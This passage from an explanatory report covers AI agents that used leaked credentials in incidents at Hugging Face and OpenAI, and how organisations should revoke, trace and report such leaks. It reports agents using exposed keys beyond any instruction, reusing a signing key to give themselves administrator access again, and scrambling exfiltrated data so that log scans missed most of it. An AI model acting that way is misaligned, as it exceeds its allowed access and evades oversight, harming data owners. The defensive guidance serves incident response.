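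The intrusion at Hugging Face was also much easier to notice, because the agents ran code on production servers and tried thousands of things that failed. Hugging Face's conclusions, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describe the successful path as hidden among the failures, but the failures also gave its software more to detect. An agent that logs in with a working key and reads a table produces almost nothing unusual, and Hugging Face's system might have missed that too.

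In both cases, agents used secrets that people had left exposed, although nobody had told the agents to steal from those particular organisations. A forgotten key in a public repository is therefore at risk even if no criminal is interested in its owner. CERT-In also observed agents working out and using the same exposed credential in separate operations, so if one agent has found a key, other agents will probably find it too. The models in both cases were being tested, in OpenAI's case with reduced safeguards, and the cases don't show how often agents on ordinary tasks would try a key they found.

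### Responding to a leaked credential

Anyone who finds a leaked credential has to stop it from working before cleaning up. A sensible order is:

1. Revoke the credential, so that the service rejects it.
2. Rotate it, which means issuing a replacement to the programs that need one. Replace any other secrets that the old credential could open.
3. Search transcripts, memory files, logs, tickets and repositories for copies.
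4. Trace what anyone did with the credential from the moment it was exposed.
5. Notify the people whose data was affected, and the authorities where the law requires it.

Deleting the original leaves the copies in place. The password in the payment example had up to six copies, some on machines that the developer could not reach. Keys in public code survive in forks, and removing a key from the current version of a file leaves it in every earlier version that contained it. The New Indian Express's *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) lists repository histories among the places where CERT-In found exposed keys.

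On July 19, OpenAI agents running a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a shared store on the company's systems, according to its technical report. A signing key lets its holder create new tokens that a service accepts as genuine, and the agents used this one to give themselves administrator access again. If a thief has taken a signing key, cancelling the stolen tokens achieves little until the owner replaces the key.

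Temporary cloud credentials need a different method, because AWS has no direct way to cancel a single set. The owner can instead add a rule to the role to block every session that started before a certain time. The agent then collects new credentials and carries on. Any hostile code on the same machine would do the same, so the owner also has to shut the machine down. Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials. It also began replacing other secrets, though it had no evidence that anyone had taken them.

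The search for copies is still necessary after the key stops working, because a transcript that held one secret may hold others, and a customer's address or medical history can't be revoked. If a user pasted the secret into a prompt, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Containing Credentials* recommends removing the secret from stored logs and conversations where feasible and telling the team that owns it. Investigators should save a protected copy of the evidence before deleting anything. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face through files it had preserved.

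A plain text search can miss most of what leaked. According to noze, the agents at Hugging Face compressed and scrambled the data they sent out, so a simple scan of the logs found only 25% of the secrets. The investigators found the rest after working out how to unscramble the data.

The investigation can also leak data. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which would have meant sending attack records to outside providers. The models' safety filters blocked the requests, so the company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It considered this an advantage because the stolen credentials in the records stayed on its systems.

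How far a company can trace the use of a stolen credential depends on what it was logging before the leak. Elastic advises reviewing everything the role has done since the first unusual call, but the thief may have started with calls that looked normal. If the company hadn't turned on data events, it may have no record of which files the thief read in S3, and should assume the thief read every file the role could reach. For the sales agent, that means 2,000 files with the narrow role and 500,000 with the broad one. Other records can reduce the uncertainty. According to noze, the agents had read one of Hugging Face's internal databases, but the company was able to rule out a bulk download from network records.

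Victims that fix only part of the problem may be attacked again. In a separate criminal campaign that CERT-In investigated, attackers using AI tools returned to such victims within days and attacked them on a larger scale.

### Who has to be told

Most breach-notification laws apply to personal data, so a leaked password does not always have to be reported to the authorities. It does if somebody used it to reach information about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers accidental disclosure as well as theft, so a company has had a breach if its support agent e-mails one customer's billing records to another.

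Under the EU's GDPR, as adopted in 2016, the organisation responsible for the data must notify its regulator of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the risk is high, it must usually tell the people affected too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the regulator only when the risk is high.

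An agent vendor that handles data on a customer's behalf must tell that customer about a leak without undue delay, and the customer then has to decide whether to notify the regulator. The customer can make that decision properly only if the vendor can identify whose records the agent read.

India's rules set a shorter deadline and apply to many security incidents, whether or not they involve personal data. CERT-In's directions of April 2022 require organisations to report such incidents within six hours of noticing them or being told about them. The second condition matters for the organisations in the October advisory, which noticed nothing until somebody told them. The directions also require organisations to keep logs for 180 days.

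These duties fall mainly on whoever holds the data. The AI providers' reports to CERT-In were voluntary. The law is less settled for a company whose agent reads someone else's records on its own initiative. Hugging Face had reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the case would raise questions about liability and disclosure standards. Schneier asked why US authorities were not charging OpenAI under the country's main computer-crime law.

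### Flaws without a public number

Customers may also never hear about the flaw that exposed them. When a company finds a flaw in software that customers install, it usually publishes a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue that tells customers which version to replace. A flaw in a hosted service often gets no CVE, because the provider repairs its own servers and customers have nothing to install.

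The July incident involved both kinds of software. Willison (2026) points to eight CVE numbers in the release notes for a product that OpenAI ran on its own systems. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described two flaws in its hosted data-processing service but gave no CVE number for either.

Providers differ in when they give a flaw a catalogue number. Microsoft gave EchoLeak one although it had already fixed the flaw on its own servers, and some of Google's Dialogflow flaws have numbers too. AWS assigned them to the package-name flaws, which were in software that developers install. But a provider that classes a reported problem as expected behaviour, as AWS did with Zenity's first report, has no flaw to catalogue. Customers must then rely on the researchers to publish their findings, or notice a change in the documentation themselves.

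Customers may still have work to do after a flaw is repaired, because someone may have exploited it before the repair. With Rogue Agent, a customer who had heard only Google's statement that no action was needed would have had no reason to check for past intrusions.
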